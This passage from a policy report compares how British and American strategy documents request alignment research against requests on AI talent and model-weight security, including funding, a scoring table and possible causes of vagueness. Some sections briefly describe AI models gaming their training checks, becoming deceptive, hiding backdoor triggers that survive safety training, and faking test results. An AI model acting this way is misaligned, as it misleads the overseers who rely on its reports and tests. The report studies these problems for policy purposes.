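The scores differ only on the published total. On success, the British fund has the firmer arrangement, because the institute pays each team monthly, after the work is done and only if the team reports on its milestones. That protects public money but could be hard on a small nonprofit, which must pay salaries before the grant arrives. The guidance allows payment in advance only in exceptional cases. Outsiders cannot check the agreed outcomes without seeing them, and the fund as a whole has no measure of success.

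Most of the British program's apparent speed advantage over DARPA's AI Forge comes from the period before launch. The institute opened its fund less than three months after publishing its research agenda, whereas DARPA took more than ten months to announce AI Forge after the Action Plan's recommendation. The institute then took about six and a half months to announce its awards. In late November, AI Forge had been public for almost six months with no awards announced, so it was not yet slower by that measure.

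The British grants averaged at most £450,000, or about $600,000, compared with AI Forge's first-round limit of $1.5 million per project. If AI Forge funded twenty projects a year at that limit, its spending would exceed the Alignment Project's total in just over a year.

The two programs differ more sharply in eligibility. AI Forge reserves the lead role for American institutions, whereas Britain accepted proposals from abroad. Particle News' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project* reports that the 60 projects are spread across eight countries. Funding foreign researchers makes sense if the aim is to solve a problem every country shares, since the best mathematician for a question may work abroad. It makes less sense if the aim is a military advantage over rivals, although AI Forge's results are also supposed to be public.

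### Whether a strategy came first

Britain published three relevant strategy documents in 2025. The AI Opportunities Action Plan, on using AI for economic growth, came out in January, and the Strategic Defence Review and the National Security Strategy came out in June. The June documents came after the institute's May 6 agenda, so neither can be the source of its decision to make alignment a priority.

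The January plan was published early enough to have influenced that decision, but the announcement of the fund does not cite it, or either of the June documents, as the reason for the program. The announcement refers to the Plan for Change, the government's general program, and cites the 2025 International AI Safety Report as evidence of how quickly AI was improving. These references concern the program's origin and do not show what the three documents recommend. A supportive line in any of them could have helped the institute win money in July without being mentioned in the announcement.

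The UK AI Security Institute describes its priorities as its own, and says it revised its research program in response to changes in AI and to "government and international priorities". An opinion column, Mint's *AI oversight*, puts the institute's budget at about £66 million a year, compared with $10 million for its American equivalent. Because the institute has its own budget, an alignment team and the freedom to recruit partners, it can start a fund even if no national-security strategy requires one.

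The American experience supports this. NSF opened its grant program on safe learning systems in 2023, two years before the Action Plan called for interpretability research. A strategy can still matter, as the Action Plan did for AI Forge, and may matter most where the funding agency has no alignment specialists of its own.

### Other people's money

The £27 million combines public and private money. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million, about a fifth, and is the only funder whose share the institute's February announcement gives separately. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and several philanthropic and venture funds also contribute. The announcement therefore doesn't show how much the British government spent on alignment research, and the amount could be well below £27 million.

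Company funding could also influence which research is chosen. OpenAI said that its contribution would not affect the choice of projects and would only increase the number of vetted teams the fund could support, according to Particle News. But the institute's guidance allows each funder to "review and score applications according to their own criteria". A company could use this rule to favor research that makes its own methods look good, though nothing in the guidance indicates that any has. Zico Kolter, one of the project's advisers, is also on OpenAI's board.

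The fund is also small, at about $36 million. The UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science* reports that UK Research and Innovation, one of the partners, committed £1.6 billion to AI over four years. Even if taxpayers had supplied the whole fund, it would equal 1.7 percent of that sum. It is roughly 0.03 percent of what American firms invested in AI in 2024, by the estimate CNAS cited, but that estimate covers every kind of AI investment and doesn't show how much companies spend on alignment.

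In 2026 Irving and two members of the institute's alignment team joined researchers from Timaeus, an alignment research group, to found Resolution, a nonprofit based mainly in Berkeley, California. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes $108 million in firm funding and $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. The firm funding from this one philanthropic grant is three times the Alignment Project's total. Resolution says the grant process took six weeks from the first conversation, far less time than either government program needed.

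Resolution argues that AI companies rely too heavily on experiments, which may not show when a method will fail. Its founders want more theoretical work, and they stayed outside the companies partly so they could speak out if they found alignment too hard. Britain's program had brought some of them together, but an American funder now pays for their work.

### After the first round

In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute promised to open a second round that summer. By August, the institute's *The Alignment Project* stated that applications were closed and that a similar program was unlikely in 2026, though the institute expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason. The founding of Resolution and a government reorganization may both have contributed. On July 22, the prime minister broke up the technology department, whose website had handled the applications, and moved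 the institute to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*.

Britain's October budget gave the institute more money without mentioning alignment. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promises an additional £120 million for testing, research and technical standards. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the package to the security incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The budget set aside another £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate "rogue agentic incidents", according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026).

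The institute could use some of its £120 million to study why training produces agents that cause such incidents. In its announcement, the Treasury left that choice to the institute and did not specify how the money will be divided.

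## How often and how precisely: the documents compared

The hypothesis is that requests for alignment research are both rarer and vaguer than requests on talent or weight security. Either could be true without the other, so each needs its own evidence. The best evidence on rarity comes from the public consultation for the Action Plan. From February 6 to March 15, 2025, the White House invited anyone, including companies, universities and state governments, to say what the plan should contain. After removing duplicates and irrelevant submissions, NITRD posted 10,068 responses.

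### What people asked for in 2025

The Institute for Progress (IFP) used AI to extract individual recommendations from the responses into a searchable database. According to IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), about 93 percent of the responses came from individuals, and about 95 percent of those concerned copyright. IFP judged 721 submissions, all from organizations, most likely to contain substantive ideas. It counted 4,784 recommendations and sorted them into 20 topics. The table shows the five topics closest to the subjects compared here.

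| Topic | Recommendations | Share of 4,784 | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 1,129 | 24% | Permits, power lines, chip factories, shared computing for researchers |
| Security | 721 | 15% | Security standards for AI companies, research on weight security |
| Talent and education | 662 | 14% | Visas, university training, school lessons, retraining |
| Evidence of risks | 605 | 13% | Model testing, incident reports, interpretability research |
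| Basic science | 462 | 10% | University grants, access to computing, defense research on reliability |

The security total equals the number of organizations, apparently by coincidence.

Under "evidence of risks", IFP lists programs to fund research on interpretability and explainability as one of five themes. Under "basic science", it lists defense funding, through DARPA and IARPA, for methods that make AI models more robust, reliable, explainable and secure. Because IFP does not describe interpretability as a separate topic, interpretability could account for a few dozen recommendations or several hundred. The word "alignment" does not appear in the analysis.

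The security of model weights has no separate total either. The 721 security recommendations include requests to protect power grids from AI-enabled hackers and to test models for weaknesses, and the talent total includes elementary school lessons. The totals of 605, 721 and 662 are therefore not a useful comparison, because each covers a mix of topics and none consists mainly of the topic in question.

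### Limits of the count

IFP allowed a recommendation to carry several topic tags, so the shares overlap. For example, a proposal for NSF to fund interpretability research at universities could count under risks, science and talent. The shares of the eight topics for which IFP gives totals already add up to 92 percent, and they exclude "standards & regulation" and "data & IP", two of the three most popular topics.

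IFP's analysis gives no error rate for the AI that extracted the requests. An AI could split one long request into several or merge two separate ones, which would change the totals.

The commenters also differ from the people who write national-security strategies. Some work on defense. Just Security, an online forum on security law and policy, names CNAS, CSET and MITRE (a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government) among those that responded. But trade groups, software companies and professional societies have other concerns. About 7 percent of the recommendations that named a part of government were for NSF, and 6 percent were for the Defense Department. Think tanks concentrated on security and export controls, while frontier AI developers tended to avoid "evidence of risks", the topic that includes most of what IFP reports on interpretability.

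IFP's totals don't show what share of recommendations concern interpretability or alignment, but a hand count could estimate it. If two people classified a random sample of 500 recommendations and found that 3 percent did, the true share would probably lie between 1.5 and 4.5 percent. The same sample would also give shares for weight security and AI specialists, for comparison.

### Other counts

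*The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) classified the same responses by outlook. It discarded 485 comments as too vague or off topic and used an AI model to label the remaining 9,583. Each comment could receive two of six labels, such as "Accelerationist" or "Safety Advocate". The safety label covered people who wanted alignment and safeguards against catastrophe, a group the paper calls "smaller but tightly knit".

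The instructions probably led the model to undercount the requests that matter most here. Carvão and colleagues told it to apply the label "National Security Hawk" to any comment that framed American AI leadership in terms of international competition or strategic advantage. A comment asking for interpretability research so that the military could trust its systems might well have received that label. The word "containment" appeared in the lists of typical phrases for both groups. In a trial, two AI models agreed on these outlooks only about 85 percent of the time, although they agreed almost perfectly on what kind of organization wrote each comment.

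The paper names Anthropic as the most vocal safety advocate. The requests it quotes from Anthropic's submission are for mandatory testing of models that could threaten national security and for stronger security at AI companies. Anthropic warned that the theft of a single model could "collapse the export control regime". So being called a safety advocate in the paper does not mean having asked the government to fund alignment research.

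IAPP's *AI in every home*, from an association of privacy professionals, examined 755 comments from organizations. Subtracting IFP's 9,313 individuals from the total also leaves 755, so the two groups seem to have divided the responses the same way, though IFP then set aside another 34. IAPP found that the main trends the plan adopted were AI education, data centers and energy, and cooperation between government and business. It mentions the plan's investment in understanding how AI works only as a "slight nod" toward the guardrails that many commenters wanted. The White House gave interpretability its own heading even though none of these analyses found it to be a leading request.

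The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map* is a broader count that covers laws, regulations and official guidance instead of public comments. As of March 23, 2026, it had used AI to classify more than 1,000 documents in the AGORA archive, most of them American. In the map, the five most covered risks include security vulnerabilities, weak capability or robustness, and lack of transparency. Misalignment is in neither the top five nor the bottom five. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* describes an earlier version with over 950 documents, in which "lack of transparency or interpretability" was among the three most covered risks.

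These results show that officials often write about opaque AI, but not that they fund research on it. A law requiring a bank to explain why its software refused a loan would address lack of transparency without funding any research. The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that the AI models used to review the documents tend to find coverage of a risk wherever a document uses governance language. The researchers compared the models with six human reviewers on only six documents.

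### The scores side by side

The table below covers the American documents from earlier sections and two submissions to the Action Plan consultation. Each number shows how many of the five questions a request answers in full. If a document makes several requests on one subject, the table uses the closest match, which is the request on AI specialists for talent and the one on theft of AI models for weight security. "None" means the document contains no such request. A dash means there is no score to compare, though the document may still address the subject. "At least" marks orders scored only on the answers already described.

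| Document | Alignment research | Talent | Weight security |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 commission | 0 | 4 | – |
| Biden's memorandum, 2024 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Gladstone AI, 2024 | 1 | – | – |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, March 2025 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Institute for Security and Technology, March 2025 | None | 1 | 2 |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation, March 2025 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
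| Defense authorization act, December 2025 | 1 | – | At least 2 |
| Pentagon AI strategy, January 2026 | None | 3 | – |
| CNAS, March 2026 | 2 | 1 | – |
| Mahmood, May 2026 | None | 0 | 0 |
| Rosen and Covino, May 2026 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| NSPM-11, June 2026 | 1 | At least 2 | At least 2 |
| Fist and colleagues, August 2026 | 2 | – | 4 |

The scores are this report's own judgments, and other readers could score the documents differently. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) presents a more elaborate tool for scoring AI policies and concludes that every such framework "embeds normative choices in what it measures". The main choices here are to weight the five questions equally, ignore legal force, and give no credit for partial answers. Two scores fit their categories only loosely. Biden's 3 for weight security is for a review of spying on the whole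 AI industry, and the defense act's 1 for alignment research is for institutes that the Pentagon may choose not to create.

Eleven of the fourteen documents contain some request for alignment research. But the set favors documents that discuss advanced AI at length, and the dashes in the table leave talent and weight security undercounted. The table is therefore better evidence of how precise the requests are than of how often they appear.

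Eleven documents allow a comparison between the alignment and talent requests. The talent request is more precise in six, the alignment request is more precise in two, and they are equally precise in two. In Mahmood's outline, the talent request answers none of the questions and alignment research does not appear. Ten documents allow a comparison with weight security. The weight-security request is more precise than the alignment request in seven, equally precise in one and less precise in one, and Mahmood's outline is again the exception. Giving half a point for partial answers changes the order only in the document by Hendrycks and his co-authors, where the alignment, talent and weight-security requests would all score 1.5.

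The talent requests are more precise than the alignment requests mostly because some of them have dates. Four do (those of the 2021 commission, Biden, Hegseth and NSPM-11), while no alignment request in the table has a deadline of its own. Money explains less of the difference, because the table gives amounts only for the 2021 academy and for the secure computing cluster that Fist and his co-authors proposed.

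Later documents also appear to be more precise about alignment research. No document before the Action Plan scores more than 1 on it, while four of the eight from the plan onward score 2. Two of those four, from CNAS and from Rosen and Covino, drew on the plan or its results, so they may be more precise partly because the White House had already chosen the agencies.

### Why weight security is easy to specify

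Weights are files, so a company can list where every copy is, who can open it and how someone might take it. RAND's 2024 study *Securing AI Model Weights* lists 38 distinct ways an attacker could steal weights, such as using stolen credentials, bribing employees and tampering with hardware, and estimates which kinds of attacker could use each one. A criminal gang may be able to buy a password, but intercepting and altering a shipment of servers may take an intelligence service.

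RAND then defined five security levels according to the attacker that each should stop:

- Level 1 should stop amateurs.
- Level 2 should stop professional hackers looking for easy targets.
- Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders.
- Level 4 should stop ordinary operations by the most capable states.
- Level 5 should stop those states even when the theft is a top priority for them.

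Each level comes with a preliminary set of recommended defenses. A government that wants a company to resist criminal gangs can therefore ask for level 3, and the company can plan for the methods such gangs might use. It might guard against bribed employees by ensuring that no one person can copy the weights, and against stolen passwords by also requiring a physical key. An inspector can check both measures without knowing how the model works internally.

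The Institute for Security and Technology's *Setting the Foundation of a New National Strategy on AI* (2025), one of the two submissions added to the table, shows how useful this vocabulary is. The institute, a security think tank, leads a task force that aims to let American AI companies put level 5 defenses in place within one to three months of deciding to do so. Its members build prototypes of the most important parts of these defenses and estimate how much the defenses would slow researchers down. The institute asked the government to support this preparation but leave the final decision to the companies. It also suggested narrow exemptions from antitrust law so that companies could solve shared security problems together.

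The request fully specifies its subject and the test of success. It only partly specifies who would act, since "the U.S. government" could mean any department, and by when, since the time limit starts only when a company makes its decision. The institute expected that companies might want such defenses within one or two years, but it did not say how much government support would cost.

On AGI, the same institute worried about how anyone could keep control of "such incredibly powerful capabilities" and asked for "a much more robust national-level conversation", but it proposed no research program on the problem. Its advice on talent was more specific. It wanted easier visas for leading AI researchers and fewer student visas for people from high-threat countries, but did not specify an agency or a number of visas for either.

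The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) was also more exact about theft in its submission. It wanted the NSA, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency to help AI companies protect their research secrets and model weights. Intelligence agencies would also offer regular penetration tests, in which friendly hackers try to break in, and officials would help fix any weaknesses they found. Companies could decline, but would then lose access to sensitive government contracts. The tests would be compulsory for companies that built on federal land.

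On reliability, the group asked the government to fund the AI Safety Institute well enough to attract top researchers and "take a decisive lead in this field". The request identifies an organization but not the problems it should solve or how to tell whether it has solved them.

RAND's levels are a limited measure of success. A company can install every recommended defense and still not know whether a determined state could get in, because a thief may leave no sign. The number of attack routes may also grow as AI agents improve. The Institute for Security and Technology warned in 2025 that agents would become a new kind of threat, though it expected some level 5 defenses to work against them too. Even so, both sides of a contract can tell whether the company has installed the recommended defenses.

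### Where the claim fails

The Action Plan is the clearest exception to the claim that the documents always treat alignment research more vaguely than model protection, since its interpretability program scores higher for precision than its action on model theft. Protection would score the same as interpretability if the comparison used the plan's standards for secure data centers instead, but those standards cover the military and intelligence agencies' own facilities. Officials may also keep detailed plans for defending companies' models out of public documents, which would make weight security look vaguer than it is.

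The two papers in which alignment research scores higher than talent were published in spring 2026, one by CNAS and the other by Rosen and Covino. The margin in each is one point, because the request for alignment research names agencies and the request for talent does not. The score does not reflect how much more practical CNAS's advice on experts was.

The NSF fellowship that Kraprayoon proposed in 2025 is a stronger exception, but it is not in the table because it covers one program rather than a national strategy. The proposal answers three of the questions, including the one about money, which almost every other document leaves unanswered. Part of the fellowship would fund security work, but the proposal shows that a writer can name an agency and a budget for this kind of research without first knowing which methods will succeed.

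## Why alignment funding is asked for less clearly

Most writers, with the exception of Kraprayoon in his fellowship proposal, attached no budget to research of this kind, and their documents almost never explain what they leave out. Hegseth's sentence on imperfect alignment, which favors speed, comes closest to a stated reason. The other explanations are inferences that recorded facts, such as the lack of good tests or of an agency in charge, made the requests vague. One way to test these inferences is to look for a precise request made despite the supposed cause, or a vague one made without it.

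### No agreed measure of success

CNAS reports that alignment science gives few reliable signals of whether a developer's efforts are sufficient. That makes it hard for officials to say what sufficient efforts should cost. Weight security is easier to price. RAND's estimate for a secure data center, which the Institute for Progress used in an August 2026 paper, comes with the assurance that "No fundamental research breakthroughs are required". Engineers can price a building that uses equipment already on sale, but nobody can price a discovery that way. The August paper gave no separate figure for the alignment team subsidies, which fits this explanation.

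The lack of a measure need not prevent a document from setting a deadline. Biden's memorandum ordered an analysis of the AI talent market within 180 days without defining what would make the analysis good.

Officials can also pay to develop a measure of progress. DARPA lists credible benchmarks among the results it wants from its AI Forge program. Some researchers think modest sums would help. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked specialists to rate 105 areas of research on AI reliability and security from 1 to 5 on two statements. The first was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The second was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. Tests for deception, scheming and a model's awareness of its situation averaged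 4.75 on the first and 4.25 on the second.

Only four people rated that area, so the averages are weak evidence. But two months before the Action Plan appeared, policy writers could have taken a topic, a sum and a period from the survey. Jay Kim, who co-wrote the survey, later co-wrote CNAS's paper on alignment, which requests research without naming a sum. Not knowing a plausible figure is therefore a poor explanation for the omission.

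### No enemy to name

Unlike model theft, misalignment can arise in training without any adversary. Officials who spend their careers on foreign opponents may find it easier to plan against Chinese hackers than against a flaw that nobody intended. This is an inference about how officials think, since no document in this comparison gives this reason.

For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) interviewed more than 20 specialists and officials and held a workshop to rank what the field should do. The top priority by importance was a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI. But the list also covers dangers without a human enemy. Rules on what AI agents may do came third, and mathematical proof that a system cannot take certain dangerous or unaligned actions, such as sending out data without permission, came ninth.

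These specialists took misbehaving AI seriously and treated it much like an intruder, limiting what it can reach. None of their top ten priorities is research into why training produces the wrong objective. The authors disclose that some of them work for companies that sell security testing and agent monitoring, and RAND asked its reviewers to look for bias. A security agenda would probably have favored containment even without these commercial ties.

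Members of Congress responded similarly to the Hugging Face attack. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced the Stop Rogue AI Act, a bill that would ask NIST for ways to discover and control AI agents, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Organizations would learn how to track agents, verify who built them and monitor what they do.

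Like alignment, a shortage of engineers involves no adversary, yet the talent request was more precise than the alignment request in six of the eleven documents that allowed a comparison. The lack of an adversary could therefore explain at most why alignment requests are vaguer than those on theft.

### No agency in charge

Several proposals assume that a problem will not get funding unless an agency is responsible for it. FAS's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* describes a stronger version of CAISI, whose director would by law be the president's principal adviser on AI risks. The center would also fund research on alignment, control and security. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 CNAS report by Egan, Michaels and Withers, calls for CAISI to lead the government's work on AI risks, and the Institute for Progress asks the White House to decide which agency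 does what.

The cost of an organization is easier to estimate than the cost of a field of research, as with the academy that the 2021 commission proposed. The Institute for Progress based its request for CAISI on a staff of 184 and a budget of $84 million a year. It reports that the America First Policy Institute, whose strategy outline contained no sums, separately suggested $50 million to $100 million a year for the same agency. The two think tanks have different politics but arrived at similar figures.

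Biden's memorandum fits the explanation that alignment funding is requested less clearly because no single agency is responsible for the subject. It ordered eight bodies to do the research and put none of them in charge. Britain also fits, because its institute had its own alignment team and could publish a sum and a schedule. The secure data center is an exception. The Institute for Progress gave a price for its pilot, although responsibility for protecting model weights is just as scattered. The Action Plan is another exception, because the White House chose DARPA to lead even though no agency was responsible for alignment.

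Congress has been slow to make an agency responsible for alignment funding. In June 2026 a House panel advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte to put CAISI into law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte had also co-written a wider AI package that included federal research funding. None of the package's bills had reached the House floor by September 17, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

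### The politics of "safety"

The renaming of the AI Safety Institute had already shown that the Trump administration disliked the word "safety". In September 2026 Trump went further and called the idea of AI taking over and destroying the world a "hoax", according to WLRN. He was responding to an Anthropic researcher who had resigned with a warning that AI could "kill us all in a decade", and to Amodei's published call for a slower pace. After that, an official who wanted money to study loss of control had good reason to call the subject reliability.

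Politics probably explains much of the vocabulary. The clearest example is the Action Plan, which has a section on interpretability and control that never mentions alignment. Members of Congress can also avoid the word. Representative Sam Liccardo's priority is catastrophic risk, and Saxena reports that he includes AI systems that pursue objectives their operators did not intend, which describes misalignment without using the term.

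However, a document can change its terminology and still set a funding amount or a date. Biden had no objection to the term "AI safety", and his memorandum used it freely, but the memorandum set no funding amount or date for research. Trump also signed an accord that promises to monitor the alignment of AI models, two weeks after he wrote of a hoax.

If political caution were the main obstacle, requests for alignment money should become clearer after the 2026 elections. Democrats take control of Congress in January, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice.

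In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin writes openly about misaligned superintelligence and thinks it is more likely than not unless AI development slows. The steps he wants Congress to take right away include protecting model weights, funding CAISI under its new name, and making companies answer questions under oath, but not giving grants for alignment research.

### Speed over rivals

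Hegseth's strategy best fits the explanation that competition with China weakens requests for alignment funding. It prefers speed to waiting for better alignment and requests no alignment research. The Action Plan does not fit, because it aims to beat China just as much but makes the clearest request for alignment research of any official American strategy in the comparison.

A priority on speed can support either a large research budget or none, and the difference may lie in what each writer thought of current models. Research on models' objectives can look like a distraction if today's models are good enough to fight with, but it helps a country move faster if commanders will not trust them. Egan and colleagues take the second view and call risk management "not a brake on progress but a prerequisite for it". The Institute for Progress adds that a longer American lead would let companies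 move computing power from the race into alignment and security research.

Speed could also be a less damaging explanation for the missing dates. Hegseth gave officials 60 days to write staffing plans, which is a feasible deadline. Nobody can promise a discovery in 60 days, but an agency could promise to publish a call for proposals by then.

### Leaving the details to specialists

A strategy may leave things out because its writers expect agencies to fill them in. There is direct evidence of this for the Action Plan, since DARPA consulted the people who wrote it before publishing fifteen research challenges. Egan and colleagues called the plan a "high-level blueprint" and said many of its initiatives still needed legal authority, detailed rules and dedicated resources.

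There is a good technical reason to leave the choice of method open. CNAS describes models that learn to cheat on training tasks, for example by exploiting loopholes in the automated checks on their code, and then become more deceptive in unrelated work. Recent research suggests that developers may do better to tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable than to punish it, which is the more obvious remedy. The model then does not learn to see itself as a rule-breaker, so it is less likely to become deceptive in other work, and developers can forbid cheating later in its instructions. If the White House had ordered agencies to fund only methods that punish cheating, it would have ruled out this promising alternative.

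Leaving details to agencies justifies omitting research methods from a strategy document, but not funding amounts, because DARPA cannot decide how much Congress gives it. The defense also does not fit the 2021 commission, which gave figures for even very small projects but no separate figure for interpretability.

Strategy documents may also avoid naming sums because money for one subject can mean less for others. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that federal funding for scientific research would decline overall in 2027 (Kovac 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). When the total is shrinking, a new $40 million for alignment has to come from other grants. This too is inference, and it would apply to every subject, which fits the fact that the Action Plan gives no amounts for anything.

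### Whether companies will pay

An official who expects AI companies to solve alignment has no reason to request public money for it. None of the strategies gives this as a reason for not clearly requesting alignment funding, but Kraprayoon answered the question "won't the private sector fix AI reliability and security on its own?", presumably because officials ask it.

The case for relying on companies is fairly strong. A customer who catches a coding assistant faking its test results may switch to a rival, so the developer profits from fixing the fault. Kraprayoon agrees that companies will quickly deal with failures that affect their earnings, such as a chatbot that gives bad customer service or a self-driving car that crashes.

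Kraprayoon expects them to neglect slower and less visible problems. Basic research on why larger models develop unexpected abilities is expensive and earns little in the short term. When a failure involves many interacting agents, it may be unclear who is responsible. For example, the purchasing agents of four hospitals, built by different developers, might all react to a rumor of a shortage and empty the regional stock of a drug. Each agent might have passed its own tests, and no hospital would know which developer to blame.

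According to CNAS, competition makes the neglect worse because company valuations of hundreds of billions of dollars depend on visible signs that one model is better than another. Benchmark scores are visible on the day of release, but it may take years to learn whether a model has a hidden objective. A company that moves its best researchers to studying hidden objectives could therefore fall behind at once for a benefit its customers cannot see.

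The chief executives' statements are consistent with this account. Altman, Hassabis and Musk agreed with Amodei's call for a slower pace, which suggests that none of them wanted to slow down alone. But they could agree in public without changing anything, and each of them could move some computing power to alignment without waiting for the others. A published budget would be better evidence of what they want.

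A company that spends heavily on alignment research may still keep its findings secret. In its June 2025 advice to the White House, CNAS recommended federal money for research that companies have no commercial incentive to prioritize or publish. If one developer learned to detect hidden objectives in its own models and kept the method secret, the Pentagon would still be unable to check other developers' models. A government can require grant recipients to publish, so this argument for public funding holds however much companies spend.

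Some writers believe companies will pay for alignment research if they have enough time to do it. Wiblin wants the race slowed so that companies can test their models and "hone their alignment techniques". The Institute for Progress's version of pacing rests on a similar belief, which fits its lack of a separate alignment research program. On this view, time is the scarce resource, so a rule that binds every competitor would matter more than new grants.

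Weight security does not fit this explanation. Companies have an even plainer commercial reason to protect their most valuable property, yet the same writers still ask for government help with it. That help may be necessary because no company can match a foreign state's hackers. But even writers who distrust companies do not always ask for research funding. Egan and colleagues wrote that the private sector lacks the commercial incentives to manage risks to national security, and none of the nine recommendations in their summary would fund alignment research. Withers, one of the three, co-wrote a request for such funding four months later.

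### What companies, donors and governments spend

Nobody can use spending data to settle the argument about companies, because developers do not have to disclose how much they spend on alignment. Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft were expected to invest as much as $320 billion in AI development and infrastructure in 2025, according to Egan and colleagues. If a thousandth of that went to alignment, it would be $320 million, more than ten times the $30 million a year estimated earlier for AI Forge. The real share could be much higher or lower.

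The Institute for Progress wants companies to publish how they divide their computing power. Its example categories are stages of training, other research and serving customers, so a company could follow the advice in full without revealing how much it uses for alignment. If DARPA pays for interpretability, a company might also move its own interpretability researchers to other work, and without that figure outsiders would not see the change.

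Philanthropic spending is a little easier to see. Coefficient Giving has made a firm commitment of $108 million to Resolution, more than three years of AI Forge spending at the estimated rate. It also shared the cost of NSF's safety program and paid for CNAS's alignment paper, so much of the visible money outside companies depends on one organization's priorities.

Large private gifts also give officials a reason to hold back public funding. On verification, a related field, the Institute for Progress notes that NSF should not spend its limited funds there if philanthropy fills the gap. The same reasoning could apply to alignment, except for military systems. Donors cannot give researchers access to classified networks, and CNAS suspects that misalignment is more likely in military use, because war produces situations that training did not cover and models learn from many stories in which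 military AI turns on its operators.

Public spending through NSF's safety program and AI Forge is small by comparison. Broader computer science grants also fund some of the work. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI told the White House that federally funded research plays "a pivotal role" in areas including robustness and interpretability. Stanford receives such funding, and the institute's statement does not include an amount for either subject.

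O'Brien and colleagues' survey comes closest to showing where more money would help. Its questions covered only importance and what $10 million could achieve, so it did not measure neglect directly. Six of its ten most promising areas involve better tests for dangerous capabilities. Respondents rated eight other areas as highly important but out of reach for $10 million over two years, and O'Brien and colleagues think these need larger, longer programs. Some of the eight involve understanding models deeply, including finding out what a model knows but does not reveal. The rest are security engineering, such as managing the keys that protect model weights.

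The experts thus rated both deep interpretability and part of weight security as important and expensive, so difficulty alone cannot explain why policy writers put a price on weight security but not on interpretability. The result also suggests that AI Forge's one-year projects may be too small for the interpretability challenges that depend on understanding a model's internal mechanisms.

O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers to take their survey, and only 53 answered between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents rated areas within their own expertise, and 52 of them found at least one that was both important and a good use of $10 million. People tend to think well of their own specialty, so this result is weaker support for new funding than it looks.

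### Reasons to stay vague

A careful strategist might also have left alignment requests vague on purpose. None of the documents gives the following reasons for its own vagueness, but each reason has some support.

O'Brien and colleagues list a shortage of skilled researchers among the field's bottlenecks. If few people can do the work, a large new fund might mostly raise their salaries or move them between employers. But Britain's fund had promising applications that it could not afford to support. A shortage is also a reason to make a definite request early, because training a researcher takes years. Kraprayoon, for example, proposes a fellowship that combines training with small, fast grants. According to the memo, more than 10 percent of projects in an earlier federal fast-grant scheme had transformative results. A program like this sets the budget but lets people close to the research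 choose the topics.

Lack of access to models and computing power is harder to fix with money. Egan and colleagues report that the private sector owns almost 94 percent of America's AI computing power. A university also cannot examine the inside of a model that its developer keeps closed. Officials might reasonably hesitate to promise interpretability research that depends on companies' permission. The consortium that Kraprayoon proposed would give companies a commercial reason to grant that permission, but wider access would also make model weights harder to protect. Officials could still use a strategy to request access directly, for example by asking CAISI to arrange it for ten university teams by a fixed date.

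Alignment research may also speed up the race. If trust becomes the main limit on military use, as CNAS expects, better alignment would lead agencies to give models wider access. Research that makes a model follow instructions also makes it a better product, so it is hard to enforce a line between alignment and capabilities work. The Institute for Progress considers an agreement that would allow reinforcement learning only if it improves alignment, and warns that compliance "may be impossible to verify in principle". But a vague funding request makes this problem worse. An agency told to fund "reliable AI" can spend the money on making models more capable in general, and would have less room to do so if it were told to fund ways of detecting hidden objectives.

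The newest reason is that AI systems have begun to do alignment research themselves. In the Anthropic experiment described earlier, models far outperformed two human researchers on an open safety problem. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have said that AI research could be fully automated by 2028, and in a simple METR forecast, more than 99 percent of AI research tasks are automated by 2032. A five-year program of university grants that starts in 2027 could be out of date before it ends. A strategist might therefore prefer wording that lets an agency move money from salaries to computing power.

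That argument supports flexible spending, but it does not justify leaving out the sum, because computing power also costs money. Automated researchers also still lack a reliable way to score models for hidden objectives. CNAS describes models that Anthropic's researchers trained to misbehave when given a particular trigger. The models passed standard safety tests, and further safety training did not remove the behavior. An automated researcher that relied on those tests could report that it had solved the problem while the trigger still worked. People would first have to design better tests, which is one of the areas where the surveyed experts thought $10 million would make a measurable difference.
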